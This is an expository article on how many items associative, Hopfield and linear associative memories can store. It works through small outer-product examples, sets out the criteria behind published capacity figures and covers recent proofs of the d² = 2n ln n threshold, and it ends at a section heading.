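# How many items associative and holographic memories can hold, and whether superposed items are stored separately

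## What it means to store many items in the same weights

An associative memory is a system that returns a stored item when it receives a cue. The cue may be a damaged copy of the item, as when a few notes bring back a tune, or something unlike it, as when a face brings back a name. Teuvo Kohonen, James Anderson and Shun-ichi Amari each published a mathematical model of one in 1972, and John Hopfield's better-known network followed in 1982. Interest has grown again lately because large language models recall many facts, and parts of them appear to work like associative memories.

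Many of these models add every item into one shared set of numbers, so that no number belongs to any one item. This is called superposed storage. In itemised storage, by contrast, each item has its own row or slot. The standard example is a computer's main memory, which *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (Kanerva, 2026) describes as a set of numbered locations, each holding a small piece of data, with the number serving as the address. You can find out what an itemised memory holds by reading through its slots. A superposed memory has no separate slots to read, but its items can still be retrieved one at a time, each with its own cue.

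### Vectors, and why a sum of them stays readable

A vector is a list of numbers, and its length d is how many numbers it has. Adding two vectors means adding them place by place. Their dot product is the result of multiplying them place by place and adding up the products. When every entry is +1 or −1, the dot product measures similarity, because each place where the two vectors agree adds 1 and each place where they differ subtracts 1. A vector's dot product with itself is therefore d, and two vectors that agree in exactly half their places have a dot product of 0, which means they are at right angles.

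If each entry of two vectors of length d is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss, their dot product is a sum of d random steps. It averages zero and is typically about √d away from it. Dividing by d, so that a vector scores 1 against itself, gives a typical overlap of 1/√d. This is about 0.32 for d = 10 and 0.01 for d = 10,000, a length that Kanerva uses. A space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors exactly at right angles to one another, but *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular random vectors is exponentially large, and that one can "memorize" such vectors by adding them.

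Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They assign random vectors of length ten to five words, and add the first two:

- smart = (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1)
- girl = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
- smart + girl = (0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0, −2, −2, 0)

The sum has a dot product of 12 with each of "smart" and "girl". The three words that did not go into the sum score lower: "elephant" gets 4, "gray" −4 and "saw" −8. The 12 for "smart" consists of 10 from the word's match with itself and 2 from its accidental overlap with "girl". Ten places are too few to identify the stored words reliably, though, because sixteen of the 1,024 possible vectors of this length score 12 against the sum, and only two of them went into it.

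Longer vectors solve this problem. If we add six random vectors with 1,000 entries each, a vector in the sum scores about 1,000, give or take 70, while one that isn't in it scores about 0, give or take just under 80. Gallant and Okaywe contrast this with ordinary numbers, where knowing that six positive and negative integers add up to 143 doesn't tell you whether 17 was among them.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

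A sum of vectors records which items went in, but not which belongs with which. "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" and "The smart elephant saw the gray girl" produce the same sum. To store pairs, the simplest memories use a weight matrix, a grid of numbers with d rows and d columns. Multiplying the matrix by a vector means taking the dot product of each row with that vector, and the d results form a new vector. The input vector is called the key, and the desired output is called the target. In an example from *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026), the key stands for a city and the target for its country.

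The oldest recipe for building the matrix is the outer-product rule, or Hebbian rule. To store a pair, make a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the target times the j-th number of the key, and add that grid to the matrix. Here are three invented pairs with d = 4:

- Paris (1, 1, 1, −1) goes with France (1, −1, 1, −1)
- Cairo (1, 1, −1, 1) goes with Egypt (1, −1, −1, 1)
- Lima (1, 1, 1, 1) goes with Peru (1, 1, −1, −1)

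Storing only Paris and Cairo gives a matrix with the rows (2, 2, 0, 0), (−2, −2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 2). Multiplying it by Paris gives (4, −4, 4, −4), which is four times France, and multiplying it by Cairo gives four times Egypt. Retrieval is perfect because the two keys are at right angles. Each pair contributed a +1 or a −1 to all sixteen entries, and eight entries are zero because the two contributions cancelled.

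Lima's key is less convenient, since its dot product with each of the other keys is 2. Once its pair is in the matrix, the rows become (3, 3, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1, −3) and (−1, −1, −3, 1), and the memory gives these results:

| Cue | Vector returned | Score for France | Score for Egypt | Score for Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (6, −2, 2, −6) | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Cairo | (6, −2, −6, 2) | 0 | 16 | 8 |
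| Lima | (8, 0, −4, −4) | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Each score is the dot product of the returned vector with a candidate target. Paris now returns four times France plus two times Peru. In general, the matrix returns the sum of all stored targets, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the cue. The noise added by the other stored items is called cross-talk. Here the right country still has the highest score in every row, although the vector returned for Lima is no longer a multiple of Peru.

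### Signal against noise

For random vectors, we can estimate the size of the cross-talk without listing the vectors. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the case of n random pairs, with keys and targets scaled so that each has a dot product of about 1 with itself. When a key goes in, its own pair contributes a signal of about 1 to the score of the correct target. Every other pair contributes the product of two accidental overlaps, one between keys and one between targets. Each overlap is around 1/√d, so their product is around 1/d, with a random sign. Because the signs are random, the contributions largely cancel, and n of them add up to noise of about √n/d rather than n/d. The score of a wrong target has noise of the same size but no signal.

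With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the signal is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 100/1,000, or 0.1. The noise is a sum of many small contributions, so it follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Any particular wrong target would have to land 10σ above its average to reach 1, which practically never happens.

But the correct target must score higher than all 9,999 wrong ones, so the highest wrong score is the one that matters. Nearly every capacity calculation uses the estimate that the largest of n independent Gaussian noises of spread σ is about σ√(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that a single noise exceeds tσ shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about n·e^(−t²/2) of the n noises exceed it. This number drops to one when t = √(2 ln n).

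*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives the firmer result that the average value of the largest noise never exceeds σ√(2 ln n), even when the noises are not independent. This is useful because the scores in a real memory do depend on one another. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that for independent noises, the ratio of the largest noise to σ√(2 ln n) tends to 1 as n grows, and that the same holds for the kth-largest noise, for any fixed k.

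The approach to that limit is slow. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the average maximum exactly and urged people to stop using the formula unless n is "fantastically large". For 500 noise values with spread 1, the average maximum is 3.04, but the formula gives 3.53. For a million, it is 4.86, but the formula gives 5.26. Capacity depends on the square of the maximum, which the formula overstates by about a third for 500 values and a sixth for a million. The formula therefore overestimates the noise and tends to underestimate the capacity of a memory of ordinary size.

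In the example with 10,000 pairs, the formula gives 0.43 for the highest wrong score, and the exact average is 0.39. For a typical key, the correct score is still higher, though the margin is much smaller than the ten to one that a single comparison suggested. The margin shrinks slowly as the number of candidates grows, since going from 500 noise values to a billion only doubles the largest one, from 3.04 to 6.09. Storing more pairs reduces the margin mainly by raising σ.

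These calculations assume random keys, but real keys are seldom random. *Perspectives in Memory Research* describes interference as a severe limitation of linear associative memories, worst between related items. Similar keys have overlaps well above 1/√d, and their cross-talk may not cancel.

### One vector, one matrix, or a list

A neural network contains two sorts of numbers, and superposition can occur in either. Activity is the set of values that the units take on while the network handles a particular input, and it changes with the next input. Weights are the strengths of the connections, and they persist. The sum of "smart" and "girl" is a superposition in one activity vector: d numbers, into which whole items went. The city matrix is a superposition of associations in weights, d² numbers into which pairs went. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in the dissertation *Distributed Representation*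 (1989), took superposition, "multiple contents represented over the same space", to be the essence of what connectionists call distributed representation. The two cases need separate counts all the same, since a matrix has d times as many numbers to share out as a vector. (Holographic memories blur the line a little, because they squeeze pairs into a single vector by an operation called binding.)

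Psychologists have argued over whether human memories are superposed or stored as separate items. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) proposed a model in which the trace of an experience is the change it makes to the connection strengths. Each trace spreads over many connections, and each connection takes part in many traces. They contrasted this with what they called the enumeration of specific experiences, in which every experience leaves its own record and the mind consults the whole collection. They granted that enumeration explained many experimental findings, but it seemed to need unlimited storage and a way of searching it.

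A list of 10,000 pairs of vectors with 1,000 entries each takes 20 million numbers, and it grows with every pair. The matrix takes one million however many pairs it stores, but its output contains cross-talk. The real saving is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because scoring the output requires the candidate targets, and listing those 10,000 vectors takes another 10 million numbers. The matrix stores which key goes with which target.

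An item is *individually retrievable* if its own cue recovers it, as is the case for Paris, Cairo and Lima. Calling items *separately stored* is a stronger claim. It means that the store contains something belonging to one item, which someone could remove or which could be active without the rest. Whether shared weights ever meet that standard is disputed. The philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that in a certain kind of network they do not.

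The small matrix gives evidence both for and against separate storage. Subtracting the grid for Lima and Peru restores the earlier matrix exactly, leaving Paris and Cairo undisturbed. Barnfield and colleagues note that the outer-product rule always permits this kind of one-step addition and removal. This suggests that each item has its own identity. But the subtraction requires Lima's and Peru's vectors, and the matrix entries alone do not determine which pairs were stored. The two-pair matrix, for example, is also the exact sum of the grids for two different pairs, one with key (2, 2, 0, 0) and target (1, −1, 0, 0), the other with key (0, 0, 2, −2) and target (0, 0, 1, −1). Someone who knew in advance that there were two pairs, and that all their entries were +1 or −1, could rule these out and recover the original pairs, apart from a harmless flip of signs, but the matrix does not contain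 that information.

A memory's output does not always show whether it stores items separately or added together. Kelly, Mewhort and West proved in *The memory tesseract* that MINERVA 2, a model of human long-term memory that keeps every experience as a separate record, is mathematically equivalent to a model that adds them all together.

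## Deciding what counts as a stored and retrieved item

By 1985, researchers had two answers to how many random patterns a Hopfield network can hold. Such a network has d neurons, each set to +1 or −1, and a weight between each pair. Each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others' values, and a stored pattern should be a state that these updates leave unchanged. Hopfield's simulations suggested a capacity between 0.1d and 0.2d. Weisbuch and Posner had proved a limit of d/(2 ln d), which falls below any fixed fraction of d once the network is large enough.

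Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, explained why both answers were right. The network can hold up to about 0.138d patterns if it may settle slightly off the stored pattern, with about 1.5% of the entries wrong at the limit. The logarithmic formula applies if every entry has to be right. For d = 1,000, the two criteria give 138 and 72 patterns. The gap widens with size because the same error rate produces more wrong entries in a larger network. At 0.1d patterns, their approximation gives 0.085% wrong entries, or less than one per pattern with 1,000 neurons and 85 with 100,000.

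A capacity figure depends on six choices: what counts as success, how many items must meet that standard, which items are stored, where the weights come from, how good the cue is, and what unit the figure is in.

### One small memory, several verdicts

The choices already matter for a memory of five pairs. Here are invented vectors with d = 7, where + stands for +1 and − for −1:

| Key | Vector | Target | Vector |
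|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | − + + + − + − | Peru | − + + + − + + |
| Paris | + − − − − + − | France | − + + − − + + |
| Cairo | + − + + + − − | Egypt | − + − + + + + |
| Oslo | + − − + − − + | Norway | − − + + − − − |
| Quito | + − + + − + − | Ecuador | + − − + − + + |

The outer-product rule adds all five pairs into one matrix with 49 entries. Each cue gets a score for every target, as with the three cities earlier, and these scores form the score matrix. The last column gives the number of entries in the returned vector that have the wrong sign.

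| Cue | Peru | France | Egypt | Norway | Ecuador | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 41 | 27 | 25 | −13 | 31 | 1 |
| Paris | 29 | 39 | −3 | −1 | 11 | 0 |
| Cairo | 13 | −9 | 45 | −17 | 27 | 0 |
| Oslo | −5 | −15 | −21 | 41 | −3 | 0 |
| Quito | 53 | 31 | 37 | −9 | 51 | 2 |

The error comes from Quito's key, which has an overlap of 3 with each of the keys for Lima, Paris and Cairo. Given that key, the matrix returns seven times Ecuador, plus three times each of Peru, France and Egypt, plus Norway. In the first two entries, Peru, France and Egypt all have the opposite sign to Ecuador, and their combined weight of 9 exceeds Ecuador's 7, so both entries come out with the wrong sign.

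If we take the signs of the returned vector and require an exact match, retrieval succeeds for three of the five cities. If we allow one wrong sign, it also succeeds for Lima. Top-1 retrieval succeeds for four cities too, because the vector returned for Lima still scores highest with Peru. If the right country only has to be among the two highest-scoring, all five cities pass. The criterion therefore determines whether the memory's accuracy is 60%, 80% or 100%, and whether we can say it holds five pairs.

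### Success, and for how many items

Exact recovery is the right test when something else will use the returned vector directly, without first comparing it with a list of known vectors. If a clean-up memory makes that comparison, a few wrong entries do no harm. Top-1 retrieval suits a system that must choose one answer from a fixed vocabulary, but it makes the task much easier because the answer comes from n candidates rather than all 2^d possible sign vectors. Barnfield and colleagues say this is why their count for linear memories differs in scale from the classical one for Hopfield networks.

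When a later stage will sort the candidates again, the correct item only needs to be among the k highest-scoring ones. This condition is awkward to optimise, so Barnfield and colleagues use a stricter one, in which the correct score must exceed the average of its k strongest competitors. For Quito and k = 2 that average is (53 + 37)/2 = 45, which is below Ecuador's 51, so Ecuador is certain to be in the top two. In their theory k is a fixed fraction of all the candidates. This removes the logarithm from the capacity formula, but it can leave a long list to sort. For example, if the fraction is one per cent and there are 50,000 candidates, the correct item is only guaranteed to be in the top 500.

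A memory can hold fewer items if it must retrieve all of them correctly than if it must retrieve only most of them. McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987), in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, proved that a Hopfield network with outer-product weights can store up to d/(2 ln d) patterns of d entries and recover most of them exactly, but only up to d/(4 ln d) if it must recover all of them. The limit halves because one pattern has d entries that could be wrong, while all n patterns together have nd. Since n is nearly as large as d here, nd is close to d², and the logarithm of d² is twice that of d. The difference is bigger in linear memories, where, by the analysis of Barnfield and colleagues, the outer-product rule needs four times as many weights to get every key right as it needs for a typical key.

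The stricter standard makes sense when one failure can spoil the rest, as in a network that recalls a sequence, where each pattern is the cue for the next. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (Chaudhry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines separate capacities for a single step and for the full sequence. The two capacities differ by a factor of two in the ordinary network, but in a variant with exponential capacity their ratio grows with network size.

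For most other purposes I would rather know the accuracy. Even if a theorem shows that no weights can retrieve all n pairs, a memory may still get nearly all of them right. In the experiments of Giorlandino and colleagues, accuracy stays at 100% up to the threshold and then declines gradually.

### Which items, and whose weights

It is hard to make a capacity claim that holds for every possible set of items. Chou, in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory Is Exponential*, gives two extreme cases. No memory can return all of several different contents stored under the same address, while any memory can store an unlimited number of items if their contents are identical. Venkatesh and Psaltis (1989), in *Linear and Logarithmic Capacities in Associative Neural Networks*, point out that in a Hopfield network whose neurons have no connection to themselves, two patterns that differ in a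 single neuron can never both be stable. That neuron gets the same input from the others in both cases, so it cannot output +1 for one pattern and −1 for the other. Storage of arbitrary sets therefore cannot be guaranteed in such a network, even for two patterns.

The usual solution is to ask about almost all sets, which in practice means random items. This keeps the mathematics manageable and ignores pathological cases, but the resulting capacity can be too low or too high for other kinds of patterns. Chaudhry and colleagues note that even their simplest network can store a sequence of length 2^d if the patterns are specially engineered, though this has little to do with recalling realistic sequences. They also tested a realistic sequence of 200,000 images of moving handwritten digits in networks of 784 neurons. Networks that raise each overlap to a power, up to about the 50th, recalled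 no part of any image, although the sequence was well within the capacity that the theory predicts for random patterns. Successive frames of a moving digit are nearly identical, so they produce a lot of cross-talk.

Capacity also depends on whether one counts the patterns stored by a particular rule for setting the weights or by the best possible weights. For networks of the same size, Venkatesh and Psaltis report that the outer-product rule stores d/(4 ln d) patterns and the best weights store 2d. A "spectral" rule, which chooses the weights so that multiplying them by a stored pattern gives a multiple of that pattern, stores d. For d = 1,000, the outer-product rule stores 36 patterns, the spectral rule 1,000 and the best weights 2,000.

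The outer-product rule is useful because it takes little computation and is local, so adding a pattern changes each weight using only the two neurons it connects. The spectral rule needs the whole current matrix for every update. The best-weights figure is the upper limit for any learning procedure, and Elizabeth Gardner found a way to compute it without constructing the weights. As Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, her method measures what fraction of all possible weight settings would store the patterns. Capacity is the point at which that fraction shrinks to zero. The method does not show whether a learning algorithm can find such weights. Mézard says that good algorithms reach the limit when weights can take any real value, and that weights restricted to +1 and −1 are much harder to deal with.

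In the five-city memory, the five keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so there is a matrix that returns all five countries exactly. The 49 weights are therefore enough for five pairs, and retrieval fails for Quito because the outer-product rule produces a different matrix.

### Damaged cues

Testing with perfect cues is simple, and it is fair for a memory whose keys are always intact. But a memory meant to complete or repair its input can pass this test without doing either. The identity matrix returns any vector it receives, so by this criterion it "holds" all 2^d binary patterns. The spectral rule has the same problem at its stated capacity, because with d independent, equally weighted patterns its weight matrix is a multiple of the identity. In Venkatesh and Psaltis's simulations, the memory recovered patterns from slightly damaged cues only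 up to about d/2 stored patterns.

A stored pattern's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends up at that pattern. *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* (Komlos and Paturi, 1988) defines the basin's radius as the largest fraction of wrong entries such that *every* cue with that much damage leads back to the pattern. A Hopfield network storing fewer than d/(4 ln d) patterns corrects most random errors affecting less than half of the entries, but the radius that Komlos and Paturi could guarantee against all errors was only 2.4%. Simulations cannot establish the radius, because there are too many possible error patterns to try.

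The small memory behaves in the same way. Paris's exact key returns France without error. When one of the key's seven entries is flipped, France still comes first in four of the seven cases. Two of the three failures are excusable because the damaged cue is as close to Quito's key as to Paris's. In the third, where the seventh entry is flipped, the cue is still closest to Paris's key, but the matrix returns Norway.

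Chou shows that this tolerance limits how many items a memory of any design can store. Every cue within an item's radius must retrieve that item, and one cue cannot retrieve two items with different contents. With d = 100 there are about 10^30 possible cues. If the memory must tolerate 10 wrong entries, each item needs about 2 × 10^13 of them, so the memory can store at most 6.5 × 10^16 different items. At 25 wrong entries the limit is about 3.5 million.

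### Items or bits

Items per neuron was a natural measure of capacity for Hopfield networks, where d neurons always have about d² weights. Items per weight is better for comparing different designs, but it treats all items as equally large. Bits per weight corrects for that by counting the information each retrieval delivers.

Measuring capacity in bits instead of pairs can reverse a comparison. Suppose a matrix with d = 1,000 has the best possible weights and must retrieve every one of a set of random pairs from perfect keys. It holds about 2,000 pairs if success means getting the sign of every target entry right, and about 46,000 if success means top-1 retrieval, for which Barnfield and colleagues proved the limit 2n ln n = d². But a top-1 answer only picks one of 46,000 targets, which provides 15.5 bits, while getting every sign right provides 1,000 bits. The matrix therefore stores 2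 bits per weight under the sign criterion and 0.72 under top-1 retrieval.

Items are the right unit for measuring how many facts a system can answer questions about, and bits are the right unit for judging whether a design wastes its weights.

### Reading a published capacity

Before using a figure, check:

1. What counts as success: every entry, most entries, first place in a list, or a place among the best k? How long is the list?
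2. Does the figure cover all items, a typical item, or a stated percentage?
3. Are the items random, specially designed, taken from real data, or arbitrary?
4. Do the weights come from a particular rule, from training, or from a proof that suitable weights exist?
5. How much damage to the cue does the memory tolerate, and is the damage random or the worst possible?
6. Is the figure per neuron, per weight or in bits, and how many weights does the system have?
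7. Is the formula a limit for very large d, and has anyone tested it near the size in question?

Limiting formulas can underestimate or overestimate how much a finite network stores. The trained matrices of Giorlandino and colleagues stored more pairs than the limiting formula predicts. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, in *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses*, found that networks with on/off weights fell well short of their limits even with tens of thousands of neurons.

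The most common mistake is to compare capacities calculated under different criteria for stable patterns. Dubreuil and colleagues give an example from the Willshaw model, in which neurons and weights are all 0 or 1. Its capacity is 0.69 bits per weight if any given pattern must be exactly stable, but 0.23 if all patterns must be stable at once. Comparing the second figure with another model's single-pattern capacity makes the Willshaw model look three times worse than it is. Knoblauch, Palm and Sommer (2010) argue in *Memory Capacities for Synaptic and Structural Plasticity* that the usual measures bias comparisons between models in general, and they propose information-based replacements.

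Another mistake is to count stored items per neuron when the number of weights is also growing. Kanerva's associative memory turns an address of length d into a much longer vector, with one entry for each memory location, and associates the data with that vector. According to Chou's paper, the number of items the memory can hold grows exponentially with d. The number of locations also grows exponentially, and at the same rate when cues are perfect.

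## Counting the pairs a linear associative memory can hold

The outer-product rule comes from two 1972 papers, one about storage devices and one about the brain. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, proposed a memory that tolerates damage as a hologram does. Its weight matrix is very large when the vectors are long, so Kohonen suggested keeping only a random sample of the entries. When the memory stores a single pair whose key has ±1 entries, sampling 100 entries per target component keeps the typical error to 10%, however long the key is. A simulation with 140 inputs used 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the full matrix's 19,600, and it still recalled two stored patterns, with some gaps, when given only parts of those patterns.

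Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same rule by modelling nerve cells. One group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. In this model, memory traces "add together in storage, they are not separated". To measure recall, Anderson followed one trace and treated the sum of all the others as bell-curve noise. Theorists still calculate the capacity of these memories this way.

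### From noise to a count

For n random pairs, as the opening section showed, the correct target scores about 1, each wrong target scores 0 with a spread of σ = √n/d, and the highest of the wrong scores is about σ√(2 ln n). Retrieval fails when the highest wrong score reaches the correct one, at √(2n ln n)/d = 1. So a memory needs

d² > 2n ln n.

For d = 1,000, this allows about 46,500 pairs. But the calculation treats the correct score as exactly 1, and under the outer-product rule it isn't. The other pairs add cross-talk to the correct score too, with the same spread σ. That makes little difference to a typical key, but a memory that must get every key right has to cope with the unluckiest one. Among n keys, the lowest correct score is about σ√(2 ln n) below 1, by the same estimate that gives the highest wrong score. The unluckiest key therefore succeeds only if

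1 − σ√(2 ln n) > σ√(2 ln n),

which means that σ√(2 ln n) must be below one half. Squaring this gives d² > 8n ln n, and the limit for d = 1,000 drops to about 13,000 pairs.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that the rule works when d² is above 8n ln n. Their proof counts about n² comparisons, one for each key and each wrong target. The difference between the two scores in a comparison has mean 1 and standard deviation σ√2, so the wrong target wins with a probability of roughly e^(−d²/4n). The expected number of errors is then n²·e^(−d²/4n), which goes to zero if d² stays above 8n ln n. They add that 8 is the smallest constant that works for this rule. Giorlandino and colleagues get the same figure by treating all the scores as independent Gaussians, and their simulations agree with it. An earlier proof by Nichani, Lee and Bietti needed d² to exceed a multiple of n(ln n)⁴.

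These results describe very large memories, and at d = 1,000 the neglected terms still matter. For instance, vectors with Gaussian entries vary in length, which adds 4/d to the variance of the correct score. At d = 1,000 that is 0.004, on top of the 0.013 from cross-talk with 13,000 pairs. Vectors of +1s and −1s all have the same length, so they don't add this variance.

The outer-product rule also keeps retrieving many keys beyond its limit. With 46,500 pairs and d = 1,000, it still retrieves about two keys in three by the Gaussian estimate.

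### Why better weights can gain a factor of four

There is a limit to how well any other weights could do. If we treat each matrix as a list of d² numbers, the sum of all n correct scores is the dot product of the weight matrix and the outer-product matrix. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and the outer-product matrix has a length of about √n. So if the weight matrix has length L, the correct scores add up to at most about L√n, and their average is at most about L/√n. The wrong scores have a spread of about L/d, so the average correct score can be at most about d/√n times that spread.

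A correct score has to be about √(2 ln n) times that spread to be the highest. Retrieval therefore works for every key only if d/√n is at least √(2 ln n), which is again the condition d² ≥ 2n ln n.

The outer-product matrix achieves the highest possible average correct score relative to the noise, because it points in the direction that attains the bound. Other weights can only even out the scores, lowering those that are higher than they need to be and raising those that fall short. With 46,500 pairs and d = 1,000, the average correct score under the outer-product rule is 4.6 spreads, which is about what is needed, but individual scores vary by a spread or more in either direction.

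This argument assumes that the wrong scores look like random noise whatever the weights are, but the weights can depend on the stored vectors. A careful choice of weights might lower just the few unusually high wrong scores and so exceed the bound.

### The proof

Barnfield and colleagues filled this gap in 2026. They proved that, for random Gaussian keys and targets, a matrix that retrieves all n pairs almost certainly exists if d²/(n ln n) stays above 2 and almost certainly does not if it stays below 2. Giorlandino and colleagues had independently conjectured the same threshold.

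The impossibility half uses a dual certificate. Each key and wrong target define a comparison matrix, which is the outer product of two vectors: the right target minus the wrong one, and the key. A weight matrix ranks the right target above the wrong one exactly when its dot product with this comparison matrix is positive, so it must have a positive dot product with all n(n − 1) of them. If some positive multiples of the comparison matrices add up to zero, no weight matrix can succeed, because it would need a positive dot product with that sum, and the dot product of any matrix with zero is zero.

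The smallest example has d = 1, where the memory is a single number w. Let key 1 go with target 1, and key 3 with target 2. For key 1, target 1 must score more than target 2, so w > 2w, which makes w negative. For key 3, target 2 must score more than target 1, so 6w > 3w, which makes w positive. No w can satisfy both conditions, so the memory can't hold both pairs. The comparison numbers are −1 and 3, and three times the first plus the second is zero.

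In the general case, Barnfield and colleagues set aside a small group of targets as competitors and give large multiples to the comparisons in which a competitor lies in a troublesome direction for a given key. When d² is below 2n ln n, there are enough of these comparisons for the weighted sum to nearly cancel. Small adjustments then make the sum exactly zero while keeping every multiple positive.

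To show that the weights exist above the threshold, they start with the outer-product rule and mend its failures, a construction they call sparse repair:

1. Split the d coordinates into a large block and a small reserved one.
2. Store all n pairs in the large block by the outer-product rule. Most keys now succeed with some margin to spare.
3. List the keys that fail or barely succeed. Their share of the total shrinks to zero as n grows.
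4. For each key on the list, add the outer product of the reserved parts of its target and key to the reserved block, multiplied by the amount the key falls short.

The reserved coordinates did not affect which keys failed, so they are still random with respect to the list of failed keys. Because the list is short, the corrections cause little cross-talk among themselves.

The construction settles the theoretical question but is not a practical way to build a memory. The share of coordinates it reserves, (ln n)^(−1/8), goes to zero as n grows, but it is still 74% for 46,500 pairs and would drop to 10% only when ln n reached a hundred million. In practice, ordinary training works. The usual loss function for choosing one answer from a list (softmax cross-entropy) is convex in the weights, so it has no false minima. If a matrix that retrieves everything exists, training with a weak enough penalty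 on large weights finds one. Training can therefore reach this threshold, which is not true of many capacity figures that assume the best possible weights.

Barnfield and colleagues began with upper and lower bounds that did not match, and worked with ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.6 to sharpen both to the constant 2. Giorlandino and colleagues later proved further thresholds, starting from a first version of the proofs that Claude Opus 5.5 generated.

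The theorem assumes that all coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the threshold is the same for Gaussian vectors with correlated coordinates, because a matrix multiplication can remove the correlations and the best weights can absorb that multiplication. The proof does not cover keys that fall into clusters of near-duplicates.

### A version in which keys do not share competitors

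Giorlandino and colleagues found the threshold by analysing a decoupled model, in which each key has its own freshly drawn list of n candidate targets. The original problem is harder to analyse because all keys share the same n targets, so success for one key is correlated with success for another.

For a fixed matrix, the chance that one key's correct target comes first is then 1/n. The keys are independent, so the chance that all n succeed is (1/n)^n, or e^(−n ln n). This probability has no simple formula in the original problem. A matrix has d² adjustable numbers, so the exponent suggests that the limit lies where n ln n is some fixed multiple of d².

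To find the multiple, they used the replica method, a statistical technique that physicists widely trust but that isn't a proof. As in Gardner's calculation for neural networks, it follows the set of all successful matrices as the memory fills up. When few pairs are stored, two successful matrices picked at random can point in quite different directions. They become more alike as n ln n/d² rises toward 1/2, where the set shrinks to nothing. The group has since proved this threshold for the decoupled model. Together with Barnfield and colleagues' theorem, this means that the two problems have the same capacity when the weight matrix is unrestricted.

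The match extends to details the capacity theorems don't cover. In simulations with vectors of up to 150 entries, the accuracy of the two models fell off along the same curve. (Larger decoupled models need too much memory, because each key brings a whole list of its own.)

In simulations, Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d = 150 and plotted all the scores, rescaled so that the wrong ones had a spread of 1. The wrong scores still followed the ordinary bell curve after training. The correct scores moved into its right-hand tail, just beyond √(2 ln n), the level that the highest wrong scores reach. Below capacity, they bunched tightly there. Under the outer-product rule, the correct scores are as widely scattered as the wrong ones. Their average therefore has to be far above that level to keep the lowest of them above it, which accounts for the factor of four.

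### Fewer weights: matrices of low rank

Suppose the memory first squeezes the key down to m numbers and then expands these into a vector of length d. This is a linear network with two layers, and it amounts to a weight matrix of rank m. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated how the limit on n ln n/d² depends on the rank fraction m/d:

| Rank fraction m/d | Limit on n ln n/d² | Pairs for d = 1,000 |
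|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 46,500 |

The middle figure is the one printed in the paper, but the paper's formula gives 0.447, which would make the figure about 42,000 pairs. Either way, halving the rank reduces the capacity by only about a tenth.

The reason is that the parts of a random matrix differ in strength. Any d × d matrix is a sum of d rank-one matrices, each with its own strength, or singular value. The best memory of rank m keeps the m strongest parts of the outer-product matrix. The strongest quarter accounts for about 62% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the strongest half for about 89%. The bound on the average correct score shrinks accordingly, and the limit on n ln n/d² is half of the share kept. Trained matrices near capacity had the spread of singular values that the theory predicts.

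For the decoupled model, the group proved that these limits can be reached but not exceeded. For the original problem, they proved that a low-rank matrix can reach the limits, but did not prove that none can exceed them. The dual certificate doesn't depend on the rank, and their own impossibility argument requires the private lists.

### The limit at ordinary sizes

Trained memories hold more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues measured the excess by training matrices of seven sizes and tracking the length of the weight matrix. As a memory nears its limit, the winning margins become tiny, and the weights must grow very large to turn them into confident answers. Past the limit no weights succeed and the length falls again, so the peak marks the limit. It came at values of n ln n/d² above 1/2, which decreased only slowly as d increased.

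They conjecture that the limit is really

d² = n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n),

apart from smaller terms. Their simulations give −2.97 where the formula has −3. For d = 1,000, the corrected formula allows about 67,000 pairs instead of 46,500, an increase of more than 40%.

The conjecture comes from a simplified problem in which the n² scores behave like the scores of unrelated random directions. To store a pair in this problem, the weights have to change one key's random scores until the correct one is highest. All n pairs can be stored as long as the squared changes, summed over all keys, total less than d², the number of weights. With 67,000 candidates, the sum for one key is about 15 if the weights raise the correct score to 3.5 standard deviations and push down the fourteen or so wrong scores that are still higher. If they raised only the correct score, they would have to lift it past the highest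 wrong one, to about 4.7 standard deviations, for a sum of about 22. At 15 per key, 67,000 keys need a total of about a million, which equals d² when d is 1,000.

So the careful choice of weights does beat the simple bound, but the margin shrinks to zero as a fraction of the total as n grows. It is less clear how far the conjecture can be trusted at d = 1,000, because the terms it leaves out are small compared with ln ln n, which is itself only 2.4 here. Adding 1 inside the bracket would lower the count by 6%.

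### Half a nat per weight

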